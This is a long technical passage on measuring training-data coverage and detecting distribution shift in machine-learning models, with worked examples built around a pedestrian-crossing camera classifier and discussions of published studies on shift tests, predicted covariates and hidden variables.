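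The expected value of f₁/n differs from the expected total probability of the unseen states by at most 1/n. In n independent draws, a state with probability p has an np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ chance of occurring exactly once, so the expected value of f₁/n is Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The same state has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of not occurring at all, so the expected total probability of the unseen states is Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 60 states each appear exactly once in 1,000 training examples, the estimate is 60/1,000, so about 6% of future inputs would belong to states with no training examples. The estimate does not give the number of such states, which could be ten or ten thousand.

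Good–Turing reasoning extends to higher thresholds. If 25 more states occur exactly twice, the estimate of B(2) is (60 + 2 × 25)/1,000, or 11%.

All this assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the real inputs. The original crossing pictures are not, since the developers took them all between ten and three. If 6% of them were the only examples of their states, the developers could expect about 6% of further daytime pictures to show a new state. That estimate would not apply to pictures taken at dusk, or to any other population that the developers left out of their sample.

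Pal and colleagues applied blind-spot mass to 1,674 short recordings from wearable motion sensors, covering 12 activities such as walking and falling. When they divided states finely by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, B(5) was 94.9%. It was also 94.9% for 275 hospital admissions, with the first four characters of the main diagnosis code as the state. For both figures, they used each state's share of the sample as its probability, which gives unseen states no weight, rather than the Good–Turing estimate. The result at any threshold equals the Good–Turing estimate for the threshold one lower, so both figures are probably too low.

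The match between the two datasets is weak evidence for Pal and colleagues' claim that poor coverage is a general property of machine learning in use. In the hospital data, 94.9% means that only 14 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that occurred at least five times, which is unsurprising in so small a sample. The wearable figure depends on how finely they divided the states. They list the number of recordings for five of the activities, and each has at least 122, so none of these activities would fall below a threshold of five if activity alone defined the state.

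Their results on recordings of two people from a larger public dataset also depend on how finely they divided the recordings into states. They divided the 1,533 recordings into 14 states by activity, then into 44 by adding tilt, then into 78 by adding intensity. The blind-spot mass rose even though the data stayed the same. The recordings also overlap by half, so they are not independent, and a state with five of them may cover only 15 seconds of movement.

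The measure is more useful for comparing states than as a single overall number. It can be used to direct data collection to the states that contribute most to it. Pal and colleagues also weight states by the harm an error would do, so that a missed fall counts for more than a missed walk. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy in well-covered and poorly covered states, so poor coverage limits it only if the model does badly in the poorly covered ones. Pal and colleagues therefore go too far in describing the measure as a ceiling on accuracy.

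### Uncovered but right, covered but wrong

One version of the crossing classifier described earlier outputs "somebody is waiting" when contrast is above 25. People in its training pictures had contrasts between 40 and 60. A person in a reflective jacket has a contrast of 90. No training picture is close to this, but the classifier gets it right because 90 is even further above the cut-off than the training contrasts were. Asudeh and colleagues likewise expect gaps in training data to be largely immaterial when they are far from a classifier's decision boundary. Meyer and Pebesma also warn that a high dissimilarity index need not mean a large error.

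The classifier was right, but its training data gave no reason to expect that it would be. The same data would fit equally well with a street where a contrast of 90 comes from headlights reflected off empty, wet pavement. An uncovered input is one for which held-out accuracy is no guide to whether the model will get it right.

The dark smear from the first section is a person one time in ten at noon and six times in ten at dusk. If the developers judge coverage by the smear's size and shape, and have hundreds of similar smears from noon pictures, a dusk smear passes every check described so far. It is within range, inside the hull and surrounded by neighbours. The classifier outputs "nobody" because most of the similar smears in the noon pictures were not people, and it is wrong for 60% of dusk smears.

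Besides an unrecorded covariate, this can happen because the neighbours have wrong labels or because the correct answer changes sharply over a distance smaller than ρ. Schumacher and colleagues note that a single training point can be enough where the data contain little noise and the answer barely changes nearby, but that a high count doesn't guarantee a good prediction. Meyer and Pebesma call their area of applicability a precondition for reliable predictions but "in no way" a guarantee.

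### The choice of covariates and distance

If the developers add light to the list of covariates, the dusk smear no longer counts as covered, even though the picture, the model and the training data haven't changed. Any judgment about coverage is therefore incomplete without the list of covariates used to reach it.

The scale of a covariate matters too. Suppose a rule requires one training example within a quarter of the covariate's range, and the training data contain days with 1 and 100 millimetres of rain. A new day with 20 millimetres is 19% of the range from the nearest training day, so it passes. After taking logarithms, it is 35% of the range from the nearest, and it fails. Meyer and Pebesma point out that such a transformation would strongly affect their area of applicability but would not affect how a random forest fits its training data. A random forest averages many decision trees,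 and these depend only on the order of the values. (Straight-line distance also ignores correlations between covariates, which Mahalanobis distance, explained in the section on collinearity, takes into account.)

Weighting covariates by their importance to the model seems a sensible way to choose a distance, and it has some support. In one of Meyer and Pebesma's simulations, the correlation between the dissimilarity index and the true error was 0.71 with the weights and 0.62 without them. Simões, Casale and colleagues (2024), in *Operational range bounding of spectroscopy models with anomaly detection*, had similar results with a model that works out the spectra of distant planets from simulated telescope data. Each input had 611 numbers. An algorithm that flags inputs in sparse regions of the training data tracked the model's errors best when it worked on each number's contribution to the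 model's output, rather than on the numbers themselves. The advantage disappeared, however, when the check rejected no more than a fifth of the inputs. (They call the share of inputs accepted the "coverage", which is yet another meaning of the word.)

Importance weights can hide a gap in the training data, since a variable that barely varies there can look unimportant. In pictures of the crossing taken between ten and three, brightness varies little and may have no bearing on whether somebody is waiting. The model then learns not to use brightness, its importance is close to zero, and dusk barely increases the weighted distance. The correct answer may still depend on brightness, even though the model's output doesn't.

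Including every available covariate with equal weights doesn't solve the problem. If training examples are spread evenly over the covariates, a box around a new input that is just large enough to hold 1% of them spans 10% of each covariate's range with two covariates, 63% with ten, and more than 95% with a hundred. With that many covariates, the examples in the box may differ from the input in almost every respect.

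Distances also become more alike as the number of features grows. Suppose an input has 1,000 independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Of 1,000 random training points, the nearest would typically be about 12.2 away and the farthest about 13.6, so being nearest means very little. The effect is milder when features are correlated, as real ones usually are. Importance weights also help by shrinking most features to almost nothing. Meyer and Pebesma rely on this weighting but admit that it "lacks a formal statistical argument".

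A camera picture can have a million pixels, so developers can't sensibly judge coverage by the distance between raw pictures. They need a short list of conditions that could affect the model's answer, such as light and rain, and a way to measure them in every picture.

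## Predicting the features of real inputs and comparing them with training

To find out how the live pictures differ from the training pictures, and whether the differences explain the classifier's errors, the developers of the crossing camera can take seven steps:

1. List the covariates that could affect the picture or the answer, such as light, rain, street lamps and the height of the camera.
2. Record each covariate for the training and live pictures, or predict it from the picture if nobody recorded it.
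3. Use the training pictures to fit a model of how features such as brightness depend on the covariates.
4. Compare the distributions of covariates and features in the training and live pictures.
5. Calculate the residuals, meaning the observed features minus the values that the model predicts, and look for patterns in them.
6. Form a hypothesis about the cause.
7. Collect data that could prove the hypothesis wrong.

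This sequence is not an established standard method, but it resembles the cycle that *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) recommends to physicists who train models on simulations: run several kinds of check, fix what they reveal, and run them again. For hospitals, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends investigating the root cause of an alarm before choosing a correction. The first five steps of the sequence don't need labels for the live pictures.

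### Inverse and forward models

An inverse model estimates a covariate from an input, such as the light level from a picture. A forward model predicts an input's features from known covariates, such as how bright the pavement should look at a given light level. Neuroscientists also use both, but usually call the inverse model a "backward" model.

Inverse models can recover conditions that people would struggle to see. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) trained a linear classifier on the internal features of general-purpose image models to identify a camera's aperture, shutter speed and light sensitivity, choosing among four settings for each. Accuracy was well above chance, but the photographs covered a broad range of settings, which probably made the task easier.

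An inverse model can't recover a covariate that doesn't affect the input. In *Towards ML-based diagnostics of focused laser pulse*, Rodimkov, Volokitin and colleagues (2022) generated 50,000 patterns with a forward model, a simulator that computes the pattern of energy where a laser pulse comes to a focus. They then trained a neural network to estimate the tilts of the pulse's wavefront from these patterns. R² on held-out simulations was between 0.95 and 0.99. But each tilt has a size and a direction, and when the size is near zero, the direction barely affects the pattern, so the network can't estimate the direction well. The simulator also has settings that are hard to measure in a real experiment. They varied these at random in the training data so that the network wouldn't depend on one guess about them.

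At the crossing, suppose the developers fit this forward model to their daytime pictures, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 255:

pavement brightness = 20 + 18 × light − 3 × rain.

One evening, a light sensor beside the camera reads 4 and a rain gauge reads 2 millimetres an hour. The model predicts a brightness of 86, but the picture's brightness is 130, so the residual is 44. If the model still holds at dusk, the pavement is much brighter than the light and rain can explain.

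This check works only because the light level came from a separate sensor. If an inverse model had estimated light from the same patch of pavement, it would have solved 130 = 20 + 18 × light − 6 and got 6.4. The forward model would then have predicted 130, leaving no residual.

Developers should also be careful when they interpret an inverse model's weights. Suppose pavement brightness is daylight plus headlight glare, and the wall of a nearby underpass gets only the glare. Daylight and glare vary independently, each with variance 1. The best inverse model is

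daylight = pavement − wall,

so its weights are 1 and −1. The −1 seems to imply that the wall gets darker as daylight increases, but daylight doesn't affect the wall at all. The model uses the wall to subtract the glare. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* warns that interpreting such weights directly can be "severely misleading".

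A remedy for linear models is to multiply the covariance matrix of the features by the weights, a method that *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* takes from earlier work by Haufe and colleagues. Pavement has variance 2, the wall has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. With weights of 1 for the pavement and −1 for the wall, this gives 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1 for the pavement and 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 for the wall, which are the true effects of daylight on each.

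### Three ways to compare distributions

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one variable at a time. For every possible value, it computes the share of training pictures and the share of live pictures at or below that value. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If no training picture has light below 8 but half the live pictures do, the statistic is at least 0.5. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution.

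Like range checks, one-variable tests miss changes that affect only the relationship between variables, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) illustrates. Suppose the training pictures are divided equally between bright and dry, bright and wet, dark and dry, and dark and wet. In deployment, every dark picture is wet and every bright picture is dry. Half the pictures are still dark and half are still wet, so separate tests of light and rain will find no change.

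Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares all the variables together. It requires a measure of similarity, called a kernel, which is 1 for identical pictures and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. Then

MMD² = (average similarity between training pictures) + (average similarity between live pictures) − 2 × (average similarity between a training picture and a live one).

MMD² is zero if the two distributions are the same. In the example, if dark and dry are coded as 0, bright and wet as 1, and the similarity at distance d is exp(−d²), the three averages are 0.47, 0.57 and 0.47, so MMD² is 0.47 + 0.57 − 2(0.47) = 0.10. To test whether a value like this could be chance, analysts shuffle the pictures between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups give a value at least as large. MMD doesn't identify which variables differ, and its ability to detect a given change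 depends on the kernel.

The third method is to train a classifier to tell training inputs from live ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, take equal numbers of each, label the two sets 0 and 1, shuffle them together, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are the same, accuracy should be close to 50%. In the example with light and rain, the best possible classifier gets 75% right. It assigns every dark dry and bright wet picture to training and everything else to deployment, so it is right about half the training pictures and all the live ones. An ordinary logistic regression on light and rain would get 50%, because the averages of both variables are unchanged. So if a classifier can't tell the two sets apart, it may just be too simple.

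The classifier's scores also help show which live pictures the training set covers poorly. If the two sets are the same size and a well-calibrated classifier gives a picture a 99% chance of being live, pictures like it are about 99 times as common in use as in training. The developers can look at the highest-scoring pictures first, and start with those if they can label only a few. But the classifier's predictions can depend on any difference between the sets. If the camera prints the date in a corner of each picture, the classifier could reach 100% accuracy from the date alone. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues similarly point out that a tiny difference can produce very high accuracy, so accuracy is a poor measure of the distance between the sets.

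In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) simulated shifts in handwritten digits and small photographs through changes such as adding noise, rotating images and removing examples of one class. They tried several sets of features with each test. With 100 test images, the best version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov approach detected 47% of the shifts, the best version of MMD detected 43%, and the classifier detected 21%. With 1,000 images, the figures were 70%, 61% and 51%. The best features for the one-variable tests were the image classifier's class probabilities, which any deployed classifier of this kind already produces.

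Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, got a different ranking on 130,486 retinal images, with the classifier test doing best overall. Only the classifier detected a change in the mix of men and women, and it needed 30,000 training images to do so 79% of the time. The two studies don't really conflict, because a classifier has to learn a difference before it can detect it, and Koch and colleagues had far more images to train it on.

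In the same study, all three methods easily detected images of worse quality than any in the original data. The classifier did so with 100 training images and about 50 test images from each source. A shift towards one ethnic group was also easier to detect if the group was rare in the original data. This is encouraging for finding gaps, because coverage is worst in these cases. But a large difference doesn't always mean a gap in coverage, as the dry July at the crossing showed.

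### Many tests and large samples

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the developers test 20 independent features, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each feature would need a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, even if the features are correlated, but makes real changes harder to detect.

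Repeating a test also produces more false alarms. A monitor that runs one test a day at the 5% level will raise about 18 false alarms a year. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes control charts with limits set to keep the rate of false alarms below a chosen level.

Larger samples also make a test more likely to detect trivial differences. Suppose the best classifier can tell live pictures from training pictures only 51% of the time. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test at the 5% level would detect this difference about 16% of the time with 1,000 held-out pictures, 64% with 10,000, and almost always with 100,000. Developers should therefore report the size of the difference as well as the p-value, and shouldn't take a non-significant result from a small sample as evidence that nothing has changed.

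Rabanser and colleagues' tests detected a difference that was harmless to the classifier in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose split between training and test images is supposedly random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of about 0.00006 for 784 pixels. Tests can also detect changes that have no effect on a model's output. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the internal features of chest X-ray classifiers in ways that left their outputs the same, and tests on those features raised an alarm every time.

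### Why predicted covariates shrink

These tests assume that both sets of values were measured the same way. Comparing a covariate's recorded values in the training data with its predicted values for live inputs breaks this assumption, but it is a natural shortcut when the live data don't include the covariate.

Suppose a covariate z has a standard normal distribution in training, so its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. An inverse model has to estimate z from a signal s = z + e, where e is independent noise with average 0 and variance 1. Half the variance of s is noise, and the best prediction is

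predicted z = s/2.

Suppose z averages 3 in deployment. The signal also averages 3, so the prediction averages 1.5. The recorded training values have a standard deviation of 1, so compared with them, the live inputs seem to have moved by 1.5 standard deviations. But the predictions for the training inputs have a standard deviation of only √(2/4) = 0.71, and compared with those, the live inputs have moved by 1.5/0.71 = 2.1 standard deviations.

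Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, derives the general formula for astronomers who estimate the properties of stars from their light:

shrinkage factor = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation of the noise / standard deviation of the true signal)²).

When the signal and noise have equal standard deviations, the factor is 0.5, as in the example. If the noise is a tenth as large as the signal, the factor is 0.99, so predictions barely shrink. Collecting more training examples or more accurate labels doesn't change the factor, because the noise is in the input. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, trained neural networks with two hidden layers on simulated data and found that their predictions shrank by the same factor as those of linear regression. Better measurements do help, and averaging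 two signals with independent noise would raise the factor in the example from 0.5 to 0.67.

Comparing live predictions with training records can cause a false alarm when nothing has changed. If z is still standard normal in deployment, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.71, compared with 1 for the training records. The largest gap between their cumulative distributions is about 0.083. With 1,000 inputs in each set, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level flags any gap above about 0.061, so it would usually give a false alarm here.

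Comparing live predictions with training records can also miss a real change. If z stays the same but a worse camera raises the noise variance from 1 to 3, the live predictions have a standard deviation of √(4/4) = 1, the same as the training records. But they are clearly more spread out than the training predictions, so developers who compared the two sets of predictions would notice that something had changed, although they might wrongly conclude that it was z.

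So they should run the same inverse model on both sets of inputs and compare the two sets of predictions. The training-side predictions should come from examples that the inverse model didn't learn from, because it would look too accurate on examples it had already seen. Even this comparison doesn't recover the true shift of 3 standard deviations, because noise widens the spread of the predictions. To estimate the true shift, developers can regress predicted values on recorded ones in a held-out set and divide the predicted shift by the slope. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) uses this correction in work on mapping poverty from satellite images. Here the slope is 0.5, and 1.5/0.5 gives the correct average of 3.

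The correction is valid only if the inverse model makes the same kinds of error in use as in training. *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (2026) proves that shrinkage multiplies the association between a predicted quantity and any other variable by the same factor, provided that variable is related to the prediction only through the true value. Here, the other variable is whether a picture is live or from training. If a dirty lens makes every live picture look darker, the condition fails and the correction will give a wrong answer.

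For *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million skin images from 29 public datasets, most without complete patient records, and used inverse models to predict the missing skin types, ages and sexes. The two darkest of the six standard skin types made up 5.8% of the images, compared with 43.8% of dermatology visits worldwide. Children made up 3.0% of the images and 31.2% of visits.

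These comparisons mostly set predicted values against recorded ones, at least for skin type, which was missing from nearly all the images. Prediction error is very unlikely to explain the gap in skin type. Even if the model had recognised only half the images of darker skin and never mistaken lighter skin for darker, the true share of darker skin would be 11.6%. The age predictions deserve more caution, because uncertain estimates of age tend towards the middle of the range, and the model placed 48.4% of the images in the 30 to 49 age group. Five dermatologists who checked 150 cases agreed with the model more than with one another, but a sample that size can include very few children.

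An inverse model can also fail on inputs outside the training range, which are the ones developers want to find. A random forest averages recorded values from its training data, so one trained on pictures with light levels between 8 and 10 can't predict a level of 4. Every dusk picture would seem to lie within the training range. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) used retinal images to estimate which subgroup patients belonged to. The simpler of its two models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each group) of 81.6% on images like the training data and 66.8% on images from handheld cameras. The more elaborate model reached 69.1% on the handheld images. Before relying on predicted covariates, developers should measure the true values for at least a few dozen live inputs, including some that look unusual.

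### From a difference to its cause

Cruz-Martinez and colleagues warn that checks can detect a problem but rarely locate its source. They use the BICEP2 experiment to show that a real anomaly can have an ordinary cause. In 2014, the BICEP2 team announced that it had detected gravitational waves from the early universe, but researchers later attributed the signal to dust in our own galaxy.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) presents a method for distinguishing changes in how common a disease is from changes in the images themselves. With 500 test images (or 250 exams in one dataset), the method correctly identified changes in how the images were acquired 89% of the time on average. When both kinds of change occurred together, its accuracy with 1,000 images averaged between 77% and 100%, depending on the dataset. The method identifies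 the type of shift, but not the covariate responsible.

At the crossing, the dusk picture's residual of 44 could have several causes. Street lamps may be lighting the pavement, in which case the forward model lacks a covariate. The camera may lengthen its exposure in poor light, which would be a nonlinear effect. The slope of 18 may also be slightly wrong, since the developers estimated it from light levels between 8 and 10 and are using it at 4. If the developers now add dusk pictures, the lamps will be on in all of them, so lamp use and low light will be collinear and the developers won't be able to separate their effects.

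To find out, they could ask the city to turn the lamps off for one evening. If brightness at the same light and rain falls from 130 to 86, the lamps explain the whole residual. If it stays at 130, they explain none of it. If it falls to 110, the lamps account for 20 and something else, perhaps the exposure, for the other 24. The test needs new pictures because anyone who examines enough residual plots will find a pattern by chance, and a hypothesis based on that pattern will tend to fit the pictures it came from.

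None of this shows that bright pavement causes the classifier's mistakes. To test that, the developers need labelled dusk pictures with the lamps on and off, to see whether accuracy changes too. If they can't photograph every condition, *Gaussian Process Assisted Meta-learning for Image Classification and Object Detection Models* (Flowers, Franck and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can help them choose. The method varies the mix of recorded conditions in the training data, measures how the model's performance changes, and fits a smooth surface to the results to predict which new data would help most. In tests that included finding aeroplanes in aerial images, it worked better than choosing conditions at random.

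The table lists common patterns and the fault each suggests. Two have some direct support. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that changes in the relation between input and answer are common in tabular data, and suggests that missing variables are often the reason. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) trained image classifiers on data in which the type of JPEG compression correlated with the class. The stronger the correlation, the more sensitive the classifiers were to how an image had been taken and processed. But every pattern has other possible causes, and a single failure can involve more than one fault.

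| Pattern | Fault it suggests | Other possible causes | Data that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are concentrated in live inputs that have few or no similar training examples | Plain lack of data | The inputs are too unclear for anyone to judge, or a missing covariate is common in the same region | Labelled examples from the gap, checked by several people |
| Live inputs have plenty of similar training examples, but their residuals are mostly positive or mostly negative at one site, at one hour or on one device | Missing covariate | The labelling rule has changed, or an instrument has drifted | Measurements of the suspected covariate, varied while the others stay fixed |
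| Residuals curve when plotted against a covariate, or its effect depends on the value of another covariate | Nonlinear effect | A missing covariate changes along with the plotted one, or the covariate contains measurement error | Examples at more values of the covariate, and in combinations absent from training |
| Two covariates move together in training but separately in use, and errors grow where they separate | Collinearity | The model has too few examples of the new combinations, or the two covariates interact | Examples in which one covariate changes and the other doesn't |

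## Missing covariates

The forward model at the crossing omitted street lamps, but the lamps brightened the pavement, which left a residual that the developers could investigate. Other missing covariates are harder to find. The right check depends on whether anyone recorded the covariate and whether it affects the inputs.

### Recorded, visible or hidden

Developers may record a covariate that never varies in training. Suppose they log the camera's height, which is 4 metres in every training picture, and the city then mounts a second camera at 6 metres. A linear model with the terms a + b × height can learn only the value of a + 4b. If that value is 10, then a = 10 and b = 0 fit the training data exactly as well as a = −10 and b = 5, but at 6 metres the first pair gives 10 and the second gives 20. A range check on the log immediately detects that 6 metres is outside the training range, but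 it doesn't measure how much height affects the prediction.

An unrecorded covariate can still affect the inputs. Light affects the pictures taken at the crossing, and arm position affects the muscle signals that control an artificial hand. Developers who suspect a particular covariate can estimate it with an inverse model. Otherwise, they can train a classifier to distinguish deployment pictures from training pictures and check which features it uses. Either way, they detect the covariate only through its effect on the pictures, and other things may have the same effect, just as fog and a dirty lens both blur a picture.

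A covariate can affect the correct answer without changing the inputs. Suppose a model uses camera pictures to judge whether anyone is waiting on a pavement, and a pressure plate supplies the labels. A billboard hides one corner, which people reach through a side door. In training, somebody was waiting in that corner in 2% of the pictures that looked empty. Then a café opens behind the side door, and the figure rises to 30%. The pictures look the same as before, so comparing them can't reveal the change, and the developers need new labels or a second camera to detect it.

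Dhingra and Sood (2023), in *Scaling ML Products At Startups*, include "missing features" among six reasons why models fail. Their example is a house-price model without data on road noise. If noise is only weakly correlated with the recorded features, better modelling is unlikely to reduce the error. They also say that monitoring generic properties of the covariates hasn't helped them much in detecting errors or finding the causes. They report this from experience rather than measurement, but hidden covariates would be one reason for it.

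### An omitted variable

A small example shows how much damage a hidden covariate can do. Let

y = x + 2u,

where x and u each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and nobody recorded u. If r is the correlation between x and u, the slope from a regression of y on x is

slope = covariance of x and y / variance of x = 1 + 2r.

With r = 0.5 in training, the slope is 2, twice the true effect of x, because it also includes part of the effect of u. The residual is y − 2x = 2u − x, and its variance is 4 + 1 − 4r = 3. If r becomes −0.5 in deployment, the residual variance rises to 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. But x still has the same distribution, so no check on x alone can detect the change.

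In deployment, the variance of y falls from 7 to 3 and the model's mean squared error is 7. R² therefore falls from 0.57 to −1.33, and the model does worse than always predicting the average. Without u, the best slope is now 0, so an error of 3 is unavoidable. The other 4 comes from still using a slope of 2.

An inverse model, which estimates u from x, wouldn't help here, even though x carries information about u. In training, the best estimate of u is 0.5x. The correct formula for the live inputs is −0.5x, but if the developers keep using 0.5x, the estimates have the same distribution as before and show no sign of the change. Information about a covariate in the inputs is useful for monitoring only if the change in the covariate also changes how often the inputs occur.

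In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue that an unrecorded covariate, U, usually affects both the input and the answer. When U changes, covariate shift, label shift and concept shift can all happen at once.

### The limit on unlabelled data

The failure in the example doesn't depend on a poor choice of check. The general argument has three premises:

1. A check without labels uses only the model, its labelled training data and the live inputs.
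2. The same training data and live inputs are compatible with different live answers, including some that would make the model accurate and some that would make it fail.
3. Given the same data, a check returns the same result or, if it involves chance, the same results with the same probabilities.

So no such check can distinguish the case where the model works from the case where it fails. A check that raises a false alarm 5% of the time in the first case detects the failure only 5% of the time in the second.

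The first and third premises are hard to dispute, but the second can fail when the analyst has other knowledge that rules out some of the answers. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, without further assumptions, an analyst can determine accuracy on new data only if the training data and the new inputs uniquely fix p(y|x) for those inputs. Therefore, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

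*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) demonstrated the limit with a monitor for general-purpose models of tabular data. The experiment swapped the class labels of the evaluation data according to a fixed rule and left the inputs unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of the ten datasets, the monitor's AUC for detecting the shift stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. When the experiment changed how common each class was, the monitor detected the changes that substantially altered the inputs. A wholesale swap of labels is rare in practice, so the result illustrates the theorem but does not estimate how often monitors miss real failures.

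### Labels, sensors, physics and other places

A small labelled sample can reveal the failure in the omitted-variable example. The live residuals fall by 2 on average for each unit of x. With 25 labelled inputs, the standard error of that slope is about √3/√25 = 0.35, so a slope this steep would almost never arise by chance if the relation hadn't changed.

However, labels for y aren't enough to identify the cause. Suppose that r had stayed at 0.5 and the direct effect of x had reversed, so that y = −x + 2u. The covariance of x and y would again be 0, and the variance of y would again be 3. If x and u are jointly Gaussian, x and y have the same joint distribution in both cases, so no number of labels would show which change had happened, and someone would have to measure u.

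*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) extends the classifier test to labelled data. One classifier predicts which of the two datasets an example came from using x alone, and another uses both x and y. The difference between their held-out cross-entropies (average penalties for giving the correct dataset a low probability) estimates the part of the change that covariate shift can't explain. In the Gaussian version of the example, the best classifier would be right 50% of the time using x alone and 67% of the time using both x and y. The method can also detect a change in annotation guidelines, which no monitor of the inputs could do.

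A second option is to add a sensor that measures u, even poorly. Let its reading be w = u + e, where e is independent noise with variance 0.25. The best linear model in training is 1.25x + 1.5w, and its residual variance is 0.75. When r changes to −0.5, the residual variance rises only to 1.0, compared with 7 for the model without the sensor.

Known physics can replace a measurement. If the direct effect of x is known from theory to be exactly 1, the developers can fix the slope at 1. The residual is then 2u, with a variance of 4 in both training and deployment. The fitted model has a residual variance of only 3 on held-out training data, so choosing by test score would select the wrong model for deployment. Fixing the slope also helps developers detect the problem before deployment, because the training residuals then rise with x, which shows that something other than x affects y.

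Labelled data from several environments can give a similar warning. If the slope is 2 in one town and 0 in another, either a covariate is missing or the effect of x differs between them. Reddy and colleagues simulated a case in which y rose with x within every environment, but the average of U differed so much between environments that a regression on the pooled data sloped downwards. Three methods designed for changing environments made similar mistakes. Adding the mean, spread and quantiles of x in each environment as extra inputs recovered the right direction, and adding a recorded covariate related to U improved the predictions further.

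Those summaries only help if the hidden covariate changes the distribution of x. In the omitted-variable example, x has the same mean and spread in both places, so they would add nothing. Adding a covariate related to the hidden one is more dependable. Nastl and Hardt found, surprisingly, that on 16 tabular datasets, models trained on all the available covariates did better than models restricted to likely causes of the answer, on both familiar and shifted data. Reddy and colleagues explain this by noting that a covariate that doesn't cause the answer may still carry information about an unrecorded one that does.

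### Splitting a drop in performance

Once developers have some labelled live data, they can estimate how much of a drop in performance comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start from the fact that the relation can be compared only on inputs that occur in both datasets. They therefore define a shared distribution S that is high where both are high:

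s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p(x) is how often x occurs in training and q(x) how often it occurs in deployment. The table gives invented figures for the crossing.

| Type of picture | Share of training pictures | Share of live pictures | Share of S | Error rate in training | Error rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75% | 25% | 60% | 2% | 2% |
| Drizzle | 25% | 25% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
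| Dusk | 0% | 50% | 0% | undefined | 60% |

The overall error rate rises from 4% to 35.5%, and the method divides this rise of 31.5 points into three steps. The first step keeps the training error rates but changes the mix of pictures from the training mix to S. This raises the error rate to 5.2%, so 1.2 points come from familiar but harder pictures becoming more common. The second step keeps the mix at S and switches to the deployment error rates. This raises the error rate to 9.2%, so 4 points come from a changed relation, perhaps because people now shelter from the rain behind the billboard. The third step changes the mix from S to the live mix, and the remaining 26.3 points come from pictures that were rare or absent in training.

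Real data come with no such table of picture types, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell training inputs from live ones. If the two sets are the same size, they weight each training example by its estimated probability of being live and each live example by its estimated probability of being from training. Weighted averages of the errors estimate the two middle figures, 5.2% and 9.2%. The method needs only enough live labels to measure performance, which is fewer than training a new model would take.

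Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. In one case, they left education out of the covariates, trained the model in West Virginia, and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to a changed relation between the covariates and employment. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. This is good evidence that the method can point to the right kind of fault. However, it didn't identify education as the missing covariate. The researchers knew that because they had removed it, but a developer would have had to guess.

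Cai and colleagues also tried a covariate that was recorded but barely varied. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under did badly on the general population, and the method attributed most of the drop to people unlike those in the training data. This time, the classifier that separated the two datasets identified the covariate, since age was its most important feature. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but over-represented young ones, reweighting the existing examples raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data.

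The split depends on the features used to compare inputs. Cai and colleagues examined a training method for satellite images that makes the model's internal features similar for old and new images. The method reduced the loss from changed features but increased the loss from a changed relation between features and answers, and it did no better overall. Features may make two datasets look alike by discarding the information that distinguishes them.

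Where the training data have a gap, the method also can't tell whether errors come from unfamiliar inputs or from a changed relation between inputs and answers. The 60% error rate at dusk might come from poor light or from crowds behind the billboard, but the method would attribute it to changed inputs either way, because it has no training error rate at dusk to compare with. The matching method from *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* works around the gap, but it may then compare answers for inputs that aren't very similar.

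*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method for finding performance drops that an average hides. It first tests whether any subgroup has lost much performance. It then tests whether a shift in a particular set of covariates, or in how the answer depends on them, would explain the loss in every subgroup to within a chosen tolerance. The method flags any explanation that it can't reject. With few labels, it may flag several wrong ones, so flagged explanations are best treated as possible causes.

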